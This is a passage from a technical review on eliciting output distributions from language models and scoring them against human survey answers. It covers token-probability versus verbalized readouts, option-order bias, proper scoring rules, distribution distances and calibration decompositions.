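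Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models. They asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from a given country. On 37% of the questions, the token probabilities and the verbalized distribution gave different most likely answers. Neither readout was clearly better at picking the most popular human answer, but they differed much more in spread. With no country named, the normalized entropy of the token probabilities ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 across the models, compared with 0.766 for people. The verbalized distributions were somewhat too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87.

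A flat distribution can score well by accident. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the verbalized distribution of OLMo 3.1 32B, again with no country named. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Its alignment score was 0.888, where 1 is a perfect match, but a uniform guess scored 0.863 because Mongolian answers are spread widely, so most of the apparent match came from flatness. For the United States, the model scored 0.892 and a uniform guess scored 0.800.

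Several other studies favour verbalized distributions for estimating what a population thinks. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods across 32 million simulated responses and found that verbalizing consistently best matched the distributions of answers within groups. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for running such surveys, advises against token-probability methods altogether. *BehaviorBench* (2026), however, found that models built specifically to predict human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on verbalized ones. Training can evidently improve a model's sampled answers without improving the distributions it verbalizes, and vice versa.

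The gap appears even when the prompt contains the right distribution. Arabi and colleagues asked a small post-trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 0.678. The model could usually name the type of distribution in a prompt and its parameters, so it hadn't simply misread the numbers. Random sampling didn't cause the error either, because the error was already present in the model's probabilities.

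Jang and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o. They asked it to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected which option it chose but not how much its choices varied. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

Raising the temperature can't correct a distribution this narrow. On some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes one answer over a million times as likely as the other. In a 70/30 split, they differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reducing a difference of 14 to 0.85 requires a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

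These tests are less informative about the model's knowledge, since describing a 70/30 coin only requires repeating the prompt. The small model also had trouble describing less familiar distributions. On five such types, Arabi and colleagues found that its written lists of probabilities had a median distance of 0.71 from the correct ones.

Opinion surveys are a better test, because the answer isn't in the prompt. On 100 questions from OpinionQA, GPT-4o's verbalized distributions differed from the Pew results by 0.22, while its answers as 100 simulated people differed by 0.46. Matching the descriptions of the simulated people more closely to Pew's respondents didn't reduce the error.

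### Option order and prompt format

A model can favor an answer because of its letter or its place in the list rather than its content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey on topics such as health insurance and employment. They put the options in different orders and measured how often each model chose the one labelled A. With k options, an unbiased model would choose A with probability 1/k on average. All the models departed substantially from this, and the smaller ones tended to give almost all their probability to a single letter.

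The bias can also favour later options. Williams and colleagues found this in phi-3 when they reversed the answer scale. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To deal with this, they reversed the scale in half of their samples.

Averaging over option orders is the usual remedy for order effects, but it can create spread where there was none. Suppose a model always picks option A. With two options, it gives one answer in the original order and the other when the order is reversed. The average is 50/50, which looks like a divided opinion even though the model's choice didn't depend on the question.

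Something like this seems to have happened with the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested. Once they averaged over answer orders, the models' answers were close to uniform on nearly every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. High entropy in a base model is therefore weak evidence of honest uncertainty. Before concluding that post-training destroyed a useful spread, researchers need to show that the base model's spread changed with the question and resembled people's answers. Many of the 43 models were small or old, and larger models may do better, but the check takes little work.

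Jang and colleagues used order effects to add variation, shuffling the options and changing the wording and layout from one simulated person to the next. This reduced GPT-4o's distance from the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any added variation would bring such a narrow distribution closer to people's answers, so they checked whether it was only noise. Noise alone should have blurred the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans, but the correlation between those differences and the real ones rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Jang and colleagues do not establish why a new order changes the model's answer.

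A sample answer in the prompt can also skew the probabilities. Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample question with "Answer: C" to demonstrate the format. The most probable first token was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they described the format in words. The answers the model went on to write were more evenly divided.

Ahnert and colleagues measured this fragility by comparing answers across four formats, with the options either lettered or written out, and in the original or reversed order. They used Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for answers from first-token probabilities, 0.60 for verbalized distributions, and 0.74 for answers restricted to the valid options. Some disagreement is reasonable when a short description doesn't determine a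 person's opinion, but it shouldn't depend on how the options are labeled or ordered.

### Saying an answer and believing it

A stable readout with no refusals still needs interpreting. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a plot showing that its token probabilities were less well calibrated after RLHF, and people in online forums disputed what the plot meant. One argument was that, after RLHF, the probability that a model outputs "yes" is no longer its probability that the answer is yes.

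With a suitable prompt, a base model's probability for the word "yes" reflects how likely the answer is to be yes, or at least how likely someone writing on the internet would be to say so. RLHF instead trains the model to choose replies that people rate highly. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in A and 20% in B. If it always says A, it will be right 80% of the time, but if it says A in 80% of conversations and B in the rest, it will be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A helpful person would always say A, or better, "probably A". A model that always says A puts nearly 100% on the token "A" while its confidence remains 80%, so reading the token probability as a belief makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

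Critics replied that something useful is still lost. Pretraining directly rewards accurate token probabilities, and a reward for factual answers could in principle do the same, in which case the probability of a model giving an answer would still match its confidence in that answer. Asking the model for a percentage only partly solves the problem, because RLHF rewards replies that seem helpful, and a learned reward may not distinguish well between a justified 70% and an unjustified 90%. The argument also didn't explain why GPT-4 was better calibrated at low probabilities than at high ones, when a model that always gave its best answer should have had few intermediate probabilities.

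The later experiments support the argument only in part. It predicts GPT-4o's constant choice of the 70% option, since a rater who sees one reply has no reason to object to "A". The small Qwen model's behaviour is harder to explain this way. It favoured heads for a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, whereas a model choosing the most likely outcome would say tails. A habit of saying "heads" may be part of the explanation, since Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o said heads in 85% of its fair coin flips. After post-training, a token probability can reflect a belief, a policy of giving the best reply, or a habit, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

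### Whether the spread survived

No single readout therefore measures "the model's uncertainty" for every purpose. Token probabilities and repeated samples describe what the model will do, which matters if millions of users will receive its answers. A verbalized distribution shows what the model can report about other people. Survey researchers who only want an estimate of public opinion can use it directly. Meister and colleagues suggest that those who need individual answers could draw them from it with a random number generator.

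A good verbalized distribution doesn't show that the spread survived training, because a model can describe public opinion accurately and still give the same answer every time it is sampled. Jang and colleagues found that, across their 100 survey questions, the error in GPT-4o's description of public opinion was almost unrelated to the error in its sampled answers, with a correlation of 0.008.

Liu and colleagues propose taking a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models, this raised agreement with the answer that had the highest token probability from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the distance from human opinion grew only from 0.288 to 0.338. The average may be useful for simulations, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of what training did to a model, because the model neither gives answers in those proportions nor states them.

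Researchers need to use the same readout before and after post-training to find out whether it narrowed the spread of a model's answers. *SimBench* used token probabilities for base models and verbalized distributions for post-trained ones, because each kind of model does best with that method. On its scale, where 0 is a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match, a post-trained OLMo 2 32B scored 19.8 and its base model scored 15.9. This fairly compares how well each model can predict a population with its best readout, but it can't show that post-training preserved the spread, since the higher score may come entirely from the switch to verbalized distributions.

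## Choosing a scoring rule

After researchers extract a distribution from a model, they need a rule for scoring it. Some rules that seem reasonable give the 90/7/3 clock model a better score than a model that reports the true 50/30/20 split. A benchmark that used such a rule would record a loss of spread as progress.

### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule compares a predicted distribution with one observed answer and returns a number, which researchers then average over many answers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat this number as a reward. More recent work usually treats it as a loss, so lower is better. Let L(p, i) be the loss when a model reports the distribution p and a respondent gives answer i. If people's answers follow the shares q, the expected loss is

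L(p, q) = Σ q_i L(p, i)

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true shares, meaning L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting the true shares earns the best possible expected score, but the 90/7/3 report earns the same score because it has the same top answer.

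Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. He proposed paying forecasters in a way that made honesty their best strategy. Scores can influence language models without payment, because developers keep the models that score well and can also train on the scores directly.

### The Brier, log and ranked probability scores

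The log loss is −ln p_i, where p_i is the probability the model gave to the respondent's answer. The Brier loss for questions with several options is

L(p, i) = Σ_j (δ_ij − p_j)²

where δ_ij is 1 for the answer the respondent gave and 0 for the others. If a respondent chooses standard time, the 50/30/20 report has a Brier loss of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the 90/7/3 report has a loss of only 0.016. If the respondent wants to keep changing the clocks, the losses are 0.98 and 1.76. The narrowed report therefore does better with half of the respondents and much worse with the other half.

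The table shows the averages when people's answers split 50/30/20. The last column is the average probability the model gave to the respondent's answer, where a higher value looks better.

| Report | Brier loss | Log loss | Probability given to the respondent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares (50/30/20) | 0.620 | 1.030 | 0.380 |
| Narrowed (90/7/3) | 0.862 | 1.552 | 0.477 |
| Uniform | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.333 |

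By both losses the true shares come first and the narrowed report last, behind a uniform guess.

The proof that the Brier loss is strictly proper takes only a few lines. Expanding the square gives L(p, i) = 1 − 2p_i + Σ p_j². Averaging over respondents gives

L(p, q) = 1 − 2 Σ p_i q_i + Σ p_i² = (1 − Σ q_i²) + Σ (p_i − q_i)²

The first term depends only on how people answered. The second is never negative and is 0 only when p and q match on every option. On the clock question, the first term is 0.620. The narrowed report adds 0.242, and the uniform report adds 0.047.

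The expected log loss splits in the same way. Its first term is the entropy of the human answers, 1.030 here, and its second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i), which is also 0 only for a perfect match. For every proper loss, the expected loss is the sum of an entropy, which is the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve, and a divergence, which is the extra expected loss from reporting anything other than the human distribution.

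This gives a strictly proper loss for any strictly concave entropy, meaning one that curves downwards in every direction, and there are infinitely many such entropies. For a fixed report p, the expected loss is a plane as the human shares q vary, and it touches the entropy surface at q = p. Because the entropy is strictly concave, the plane lies above the surface everywhere else, so reporting p when the true shares are a different q always gives a higher expected loss than reporting q.

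The choice of proper score still matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Log loss and Brier loss differ most on rare answers. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 possible answers, where the first has a probability of 90.1% and each of the others has 0.1%. A forecast that puts all its probability on the first answer has an infinite log loss. Its Brier loss is 0.198, barely above the best possible 0.188, even though it assigns zero probability to 99 answers that together have a 9.9% chance.

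An infinite loss is a practical problem because models sometimes give 0% to an option that a few people choose. Researchers usually replace the zero with a small number, but the score then depends on which number they choose. If a model gave 0% to changing the clocks, which 20% of people want, replacing the zero with 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would raise its expected log loss by 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, nearly as much as the whole penalty for the 90/7/3 report.

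Log loss is practical because it needs only the probability of the answer the respondent gave. With three or more options, it is essentially the only proper score with this property. Shao and colleagues point out that developers can therefore use it to train models on text, where nobody could list the probability of every possible passage. The advantage matters less for a survey question with five options.

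Neither loss accounts for the order of the options. Suppose the question is whether to stop changing the clocks, with the options "support", "neither" and "oppose", and a respondent answers "support". One model splits its probability evenly between "support" and "neither", and another splits it evenly between "support" and "oppose". Both have a Brier loss of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, although the first model put the rest of its probability closer to the respondent's answer.

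The ranked probability score corrects this by working with running totals. Let P_k be the probability the model gives to the first k options, and let O_k be 1 if the respondent's answer is among them and 0 if not. With m options, the loss is

Σ (P_k − O_k)², for k from 1 to m − 1

The first model now has a loss of 0.25 and the second 0.5. The reasoning that makes the Brier loss strictly proper applies at each point where the scale can be cut in two, so this rule is strictly proper too. If the answers to this question also split 50/30/20, the expected losses are 0.410 for the true shares, 0.599 for the narrowed report and 0.456 for the uniform one. For numerical answers, such as hours of sleep, Gneiting and Raftery describe a continuous version that weather forecasters use widely.

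### Scores that reward a narrow distribution

The last column of the table shows the average probability given to the respondent's answer. This score is improper, although it seems a reasonable measure of how well a model predicts people. The narrowed report gets 0.477, while the true shares get only 0.380. A model that always gave standard time a probability of 1 would do best, with 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and explain that it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcome.

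Exact-match accuracy on sampled answers can be the linear score under another name. If a researcher samples one answer from the model and checks whether it matches a respondent's, the chance of a match is Σ p_i q_i, the same formula. This accuracy therefore tends to rise when the model's distribution narrows around the right answer. One would expect narrowing alone to produce a small gain in accuracy and a large fall in spread after fine-tuning.

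Distances between distributions can have the same problem. A researcher might treat each respondent's answer as a distribution with 100% on one option, then average the model's total variation distance from these distributions. Each distance is 1 − p_i, and the average is 0.523 for the narrowed report and 0.620 for the true shares, so the narrowed report again looks better. Waghmare and Ziegel state that KL divergence is the only distance in the large family that includes total variation that comes from a proper score.

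Gneiting and Raftery show that, for ordered options, a score based on squared distance along the scale is improper too. If the options are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and people again split 50/30/20, the average squared difference between an answer sampled from the model and a respondent's answer is 1.22 for the true shares and 1.11 for the narrowed report. A model that always gave the middle answer would score even better, at 0.70, although only 30% of people chose it. Czolgowski and Iyasele found a model that behaved much like this on a ten-point question about religion. Among middle-aged American men, 37% chose 10 and the rest were widely spread, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5.

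### Single respondents and known shares

These problems arise only when researchers compare a model with one respondent at a time. If they know what share of the whole population gives each answer, total variation is a sound measure, because it is 0 only when the model's probabilities match those shares. So researchers first need to determine which kind of data they have.

When a prompt describes a respondent's age, region, job and religion, the survey may include only one such person. The researcher then can't compare the model's probabilities with the share of such people who give each answer, but can still average a proper loss over thousands of respondents. The model with the right probabilities will have the lowest expected loss.

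Such an average needs a fair number of answers to be reliable. On the clock question, the average Brier losses of the true and narrowed reports would differ by about two standard errors after 25 respondents. Distinguishing the true shares from a uniform guess would take about 115 respondents. Those figures assume independent respondents, and several answers from the same person would count for less than the same number from different people.

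The average loss also depends on how divided people are. A model that reports people's exact 50/30/20 split on the clock question has a Brier loss of 0.620. Suppose that on another question people split 95/4/1 and a model reports 80/15/5. Its loss is only 0.132, although its report is wrong. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across sets of forecasts that differ in how predictable they are. If one model's benchmark contains more contested questions than another's, the two models' raw losses aren't comparable.

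This seems to be one reason why researchers who study disagreement among annotators have looked for alternatives to cross-entropy (the expected log loss). In *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) found that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results and that simple distances behaved more intuitively, at least for questions with two answers. A shared task the following year, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, 2025), also tested new measures beyond cross-entropy. Where the human shares are known, subtracting their entropy from the cross-entropy removes one source of confusion, because a perfect report then scores 0 on every question.

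Meteorologists often use a skill score instead, which rescales a loss so that a reference forecast gets 0 and an ideal one, usually one that predicts every outcome with certainty, gets 1. With a uniform guess as the reference, the true clock shares would have a Brier skill of only 0.07, because no single report can predict every respondent. The narrowed report would have −0.29. A reader unaware of that limit might think a model that scored 0.07 had failed. Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying loss is proper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score the incentive to misreport fades as the number of forecasts grows.

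### Distances to known shares

When the real shares are known, researchers mostly choose among four distances. One is total variation, which Arabi and colleagues describe as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. The narrowed clock report overstates support for standard time by 40 points, and this is its total variation from the real shares. So 40% of its simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match those shares.

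KL divergence is the extra log loss from the previous calculation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1, as in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The Wasserstein distance is for ordered options. It sums the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals, Σ |P_k − Q_k|, which gives the average number of steps along the scale that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

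| Distance from 50/30/20 | Narrowed (90/7/3) | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.148 | 0.025 |
| KL divergence (natural logarithm) | 0.522 | 0.069 |
| Wasserstein distance, if ordered | 0.57 steps | 0.30 steps |

The narrowed report is further away by all four measures, from about twice as far by Wasserstein distance to more than seven times as far by KL divergence. Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and gives 0.38 and 0.16 for the two reports. Readers need to check whether a paper used the distance or the divergence before comparing its figures with another paper's.

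**Zero probabilities.** KL divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that someone chose. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances stay finite. Partly for this reason, *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which compares models' predictions about voters with surveys, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered characteristics such as gender.

KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that reversing the order could change a study's conclusion. Suppose people split 90/10 on a question, one model splits 99/1 and another splits 70/30. With the human shares first, the divergence is 0.144 for the 99/1 model and 0.116 for the 70/30 model, so the 70/30 model is closer. With the model's shares first, the divergences are 0.071 and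 0.154, so the 99/1 model is closer. A study of whether models lose the spread of human answers should put the human shares first, which corresponds to log loss and heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to answers that people give.

**Rare answers.** Total variation counts an error of two percentage points the same wherever it occurs. If 2% of people hold a view and the model assigns it 0%, that error counts the same as reporting 48% instead of 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the missing view nearly 70 times the weight of the other error. The better choice depends on the study. A researcher drawing a sample of 1,000 simulated voters may care about both errors equally, while one studying whether a small minority has vanished needs a measure that gives the missing view more weight.

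Only the Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answer options into account. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose it because moving probability from "strongly agree" to "agree" should be penalized less than moving it to "strongly disagree". It assumes that the steps along the scale are equal, which is debatable. It can also be lenient towards a model that misses polarization. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, half the public strongly agrees with a policy and half strongly disagrees. A uniform guess over the five options is 0.8 steps from the public's answers, while a model that always strongly agrees is 2 steps away. Under total variation, the uniform guess scores worse, at 0.6 against 0.5, because it puts 60% of its probability on options nobody chose.

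*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of distance on OpinionQA questions, along with their average and confidence intervals from resampling the responses. Reporting the two separately is useful because a model can be wrong about how many people hold each view but roughly right about where they stand on the scale, which the average alone wouldn't show.

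Researchers can also use these distances to compare a model with itself. The conformity study, for example, compared a model's answers when it was alone with its answers in a group. Researchers could compare answers from before and after post-training in the same way, but a large distance would show only that the model had changed. If a base model answered the clock question 20/30/50 and post-training moved it to 50/30/20, the two versions would be 0.30 apart, and the post-trained version would match the public exactly.

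### When two metrics disagree about the same models

A study of cybersecurity surveys shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) took published survey results from 20 practitioners who handle security alarms. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, to answer as a population of such experts, and ran each model ten times. Each model's answers hardly varied between runs, so random sampling couldn't explain how far they were from the experts' answers.

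By Jensen–Shannon divergence, the models seemed close to the experts. By chi-square divergence, most were far away, and their ranking changed markedly. The chi-square measure is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P_i − Q_i)² / Q_i

where P is the model's distribution and Q is the human one. Dividing by the human share makes an error on a rare answer very expensive. Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models reproduced the general shape of the answers but gave too much probability to options that few experts had chosen.

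Suppose people split 60/39/1 across three options and a model gives 55/35/10. The study reported agreement as 1 − JSD and as 1/(1 + χ²), both of which equal 1 for a perfect match. This model scores 0.97 on the first (with base-2 logarithms) and 0.55 on the second, which is low almost entirely because of the third option. The narrowed clock model scores 0.85 and 0.61. So the chi-square measure gives a lower score to a model that is 9 points off by total variation than to one that is 40 points off.

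The two measures of agreement also have different scales, so a gap between them doesn't by itself show that a model is good in one respect and bad in another. With 20 practitioners, an option that one person chose has a share of 5% and a standard error of nearly 5 points. Chi-square divides by such shares, so it depends heavily on whether one or two people happened to pick an option. The study does show that whether a model is close to the experts can depend on the metric, but chi-square seems a poor choice for so small a sample.

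### The distance that chance produces

Even a perfect model will rarely match a set of human shares exactly if researchers measure it by sampling. A model that draws its answers from the true 50/30/20 split has an average total variation distance of 0.25 with five draws, 0.17 with 10, 0.05 with 100 and 0.02 with 500. The distance shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

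The number of options also affects the distance. With 100 draws, a perfect sampler averages a distance of 0.04 on a question with two equally popular answers and 0.12 on one with ten. A raw distance of 0.12 could therefore come from a flawless model on the ten-answer question or a clearly flawed model on the two-answer question. For this reason, Arabi and colleagues argue that raw distances aren't comparable across targets.

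They call their correction for chance excess total variation:

excess TV = TV(p̂_n, q) − E[TV(q̂_n, q)]

Here p̂_n is the distribution of n answers drawn from the model, and q̂_n is the distribution of n answers drawn from the target q. The second term can be computed by drawing many samples of size n from q and averaging their distances from q. A perfect sampler can have a slightly negative excess in a single run. In tests with 500 draws per target, a small untrained model had a median excess of 0.59 across 100 targets, so chance explained very little of its error.

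The correction is exact only for a perfect sampler. The narrowed clock model's samples almost always have too much standard time and too little of everything else, so with 100 draws its average measured distance is the correct 0.40. Subtracting 0.05 leaves 0.35, which is too low. With 500 draws, the corrected distance is 0.38. This matters little when comparing models with the same number of draws, but a smaller sample can make a narrow model look better.

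The squared distance from the Brier proof has a cleaner correction. Sampling adds Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/n to it on average, where p is the model's distribution. Researchers can estimate that amount from the same sample as Σ p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)/(n − 1) and subtract it, which makes the result correct on average for any model. Arabi and colleagues mention an equivalent correction in connection with their training method. But squared distances are harder to interpret than total variation, so a study could reasonably report both.

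Excess total variation also requires an exactly known target, such as one stated in the prompt. But survey shares have their own sampling error. If 100 people answered the clock question and a researcher drew 100 answers from a perfect model, the two samples would be about 0.08 apart on average. With 10,000 draws from the model, the average distance would still be about 0.05 because of sampling error in the 100 human answers.

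A second group of people can provide a more realistic baseline, one that includes ordinary disagreement about how to use the labels. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) repeatedly split the human labels in two and compared the halves. With detailed labels, the total variation distance was 0.45 between the halves, 0.49 between a group of models and the humans, and 0.75 between a randomized baseline and the humans. The models were almost as close to the humans as the human halves were to each other, although 0.49 would look poor without that comparison.

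With broader labels, the models' distance fell to 0.32, but the distance between the human halves fell further, to 0.19, so the models were further behind. Comparing halves probably overstates the noise somewhat, because each half contains fewer judgements than the full set. Even so, no fixed threshold would have been right for both kinds of label.

### Matching the score to the data

| Data | Suitable measure | Main caution |
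|---|---|---|
| Single respondents, unordered options | Brier loss | Hardly registers the loss of rare answers |
| Single respondents, ordered options | Ranked probability score | Assumes that the steps on the scale are equal |
| Known shares, unordered options | Total variation | Gives rare answers no extra weight |
| Known shares, ordered options | Wasserstein distance, with total variation beside it | Can be lenient when opinion is polarized |
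| Rare answers are the main interest | Log loss or KL divergence, human shares first | Needs many respondents and a stated rule for zeros |
| Answers sampled from the model | Excess total variation or corrected squared distance | Survey shares have sampling error too |

Forecasting questions should be scored like single respondents' answers, because each event happens only once. Brier loss and log loss both work, but log loss is better if a confident mistake would have serious consequences.

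Many survey questions combine an ordered scale with an option that has no place in the order. For example, a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" often includes "don't know". Putting "don't know" in the middle would treat people with no opinion as moderates. It is safer to score "don't know" separately, as a question with two outcomes, and then apply the ranked probability score or the Wasserstein distance to the other answers.

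## Telling calibration apart from sharpness

A model can score badly because it gives nearly the same flat distribution for every question, or because it correctly identifies which way people lean but exaggerates the lean. A proper score combines both faults in one total, so researchers who want to know what post-training did to a model have to decompose the score.

### The sharpest forecast that is still calibrated

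In 2007, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed choosing between forecasters by maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) quotes their definitions, in which sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. A researcher can therefore measure a model's sharpness, but not its calibration, before anyone has answered the survey.

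The rule is to choose, from the forecasters who pass the calibration test, the one who makes the most confident forecasts. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by replacing 60% with 95%. Calibration isn't enough by itself because a forecaster can achieve it by giving the long-run average every time, which isn't useful. The rule is still standard advice, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) repeats it for models that make predictions from tables of data.

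The rule follows from splitting a proper loss into an entropy and a divergence. For perfectly calibrated forecasts, the divergence is zero, so the expected loss is the average entropy of the forecasts, and the forecaster with the lowest average entropy has the lowest expected loss. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) credits Tsyplakov with a 2011 proof, but adds that Tsyplakov doubted the rule's practical value because it applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts. Language models rarely meet that condition. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) also points out that not everyone accepts sharpness as a separate criterion. Since a proper score already rewards justified sharpness, sharpness seems best used to diagnose a model, not as a goal in itself.

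Entropy is a common measure of sharpness, but very different distributions can have almost the same entropy. With three options, 50/50/0 and 77/11.5/11.5 have normalized entropies of 0.63 and 0.64, although the first gives one option no probability. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) proposes an alternative that runs from 0 for a uniform distribution to 1 for certainty. With three options, it equals the largest probability minus the smallest, so it is 0.30 for the true clock shares and 0.87 for the narrowed report. It separates the two distributions above (0.50 and 0.66), but it doesn't show that an option has no probability either.

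### Splitting the Brier loss

For yes/no questions, researchers often use a shorter form of the Brier loss, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model assigned to yes, and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. This is half the loss that the multi-option formula gives.

To split the loss, sort the answers into groups by the probability the model gave. In group k, the model gave p_k every time, there are n_k answers, and a share o_k of them are yes. By the same algebra that showed the Brier loss to be strictly proper, the average loss in the group is

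(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

Here o_k(1 − o_k) is the variance of the answers within the group. Now let o be the share of yes among all N answers. Their total variance, o(1 − o), is the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups. Averaging the loss over all groups and substituting gives

Brier loss = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

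Reliability, despite its name, measures error, so 0 is perfect. Resolution measures how much people's answers differ from one group of questions to the next. It is high when the model's probabilities separate the questions to which most people say yes from those to which most say no. Uncertainty depends only on people's answers, so it is the same for every model tested on the same survey.

Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) generalizes it to every strictly proper score and any number of options. In the general version, the score's divergence replaces the squared differences, and its entropy replaces o(1 − o).

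Suppose a survey has many yes/no questions. On half of them 80% of people say yes, and on the other half 20% do. Model A gives yes a probability of 50% on every question. Model B gives the true shares, 80% or 20%. Model C favors the majority answer each time but gives yes a probability of 98% or 2%. Uncertainty is 0.25 for all three.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
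| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| B (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| C (98% or 2%) | 0.0324 | 0.09 | 0.192 | 0.799 |

A and B are both calibrated, and the sharpness rule correctly selects B. But the ranking of A and C depends on the score. C has the better Brier loss, and even a model that gave 100% or 0% would beat A, with a loss of 0.20. By log loss, C is worse than A, as is any model more confident than about 96%. Bröcker warns that a proper score doesn't determine in general whether an unreliable forecaster will beat a less informative one, because one fault can outweigh the other.

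Now suppose A is a base model and C is its post-trained version. Post-training improved the Brier loss but worsened the log loss. Under either loss, the decomposition shows that the model became able to tell the two kinds of question apart but also became overconfident. If the base model had been B instead, both losses would have got worse, but the resolution would have stayed at 0.09. No information would have been lost, and a temperature of about 2.8 would turn 98% back into 80%.

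Changing the temperature cannot turn A into B. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) explains that adjusting a model's probabilities afterwards can improve only its reliability. To recover lost information, developers have to change the model itself. In the temperature test by Meister and colleagues, rescaling helped GPT-4 far more than Llama 3, so GPT-4's main fault was probably like C's.

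Probabilities can have high resolution and still point the wrong way. Pohle's example is a forecaster who has good information but reverses its sign. A model that gave 20% where 80% of people say yes, and 80% where 20% do, would have the same resolution as B, because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the probabilities. Its reliability would be 0.36 and its Brier loss 0.52, twice that of A.

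Bröcker notes that some people call the resolution term "sharpness". Resolution and sharpness agree only when a model is calibrated. If C's probabilities were accurate, its average Brier loss would be 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Its actual loss is 0.192, nearly ten times as much. For B, both figures are 0.16.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the probabilities a model gave, on the horizontal axis, against how often the answer was yes, on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, as do A's single point at (50%, 50%) and B's two points at (20%, 20%) and (80%, 80%). C's points are at (2%, 20%) and (98%, 80%), so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

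Real models seldom give exactly the same probability twice, so researchers sort the probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point for each. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) |o_m − p_m|

where bin m has n_m answers, a share o_m of them are yes, and p_m is the average probability the model gave. C has an ECE of 0.18. A and B both have an ECE of 0, which shows that ECE ignores resolution.

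ECE is common in work on answer confidence, where the outcome is whether the model's answer was correct. For example, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) used it in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* to test models that state their confidence in answers to mathematics problems. They note that ECE depends on the number of bins and where the bin boundaries fall.

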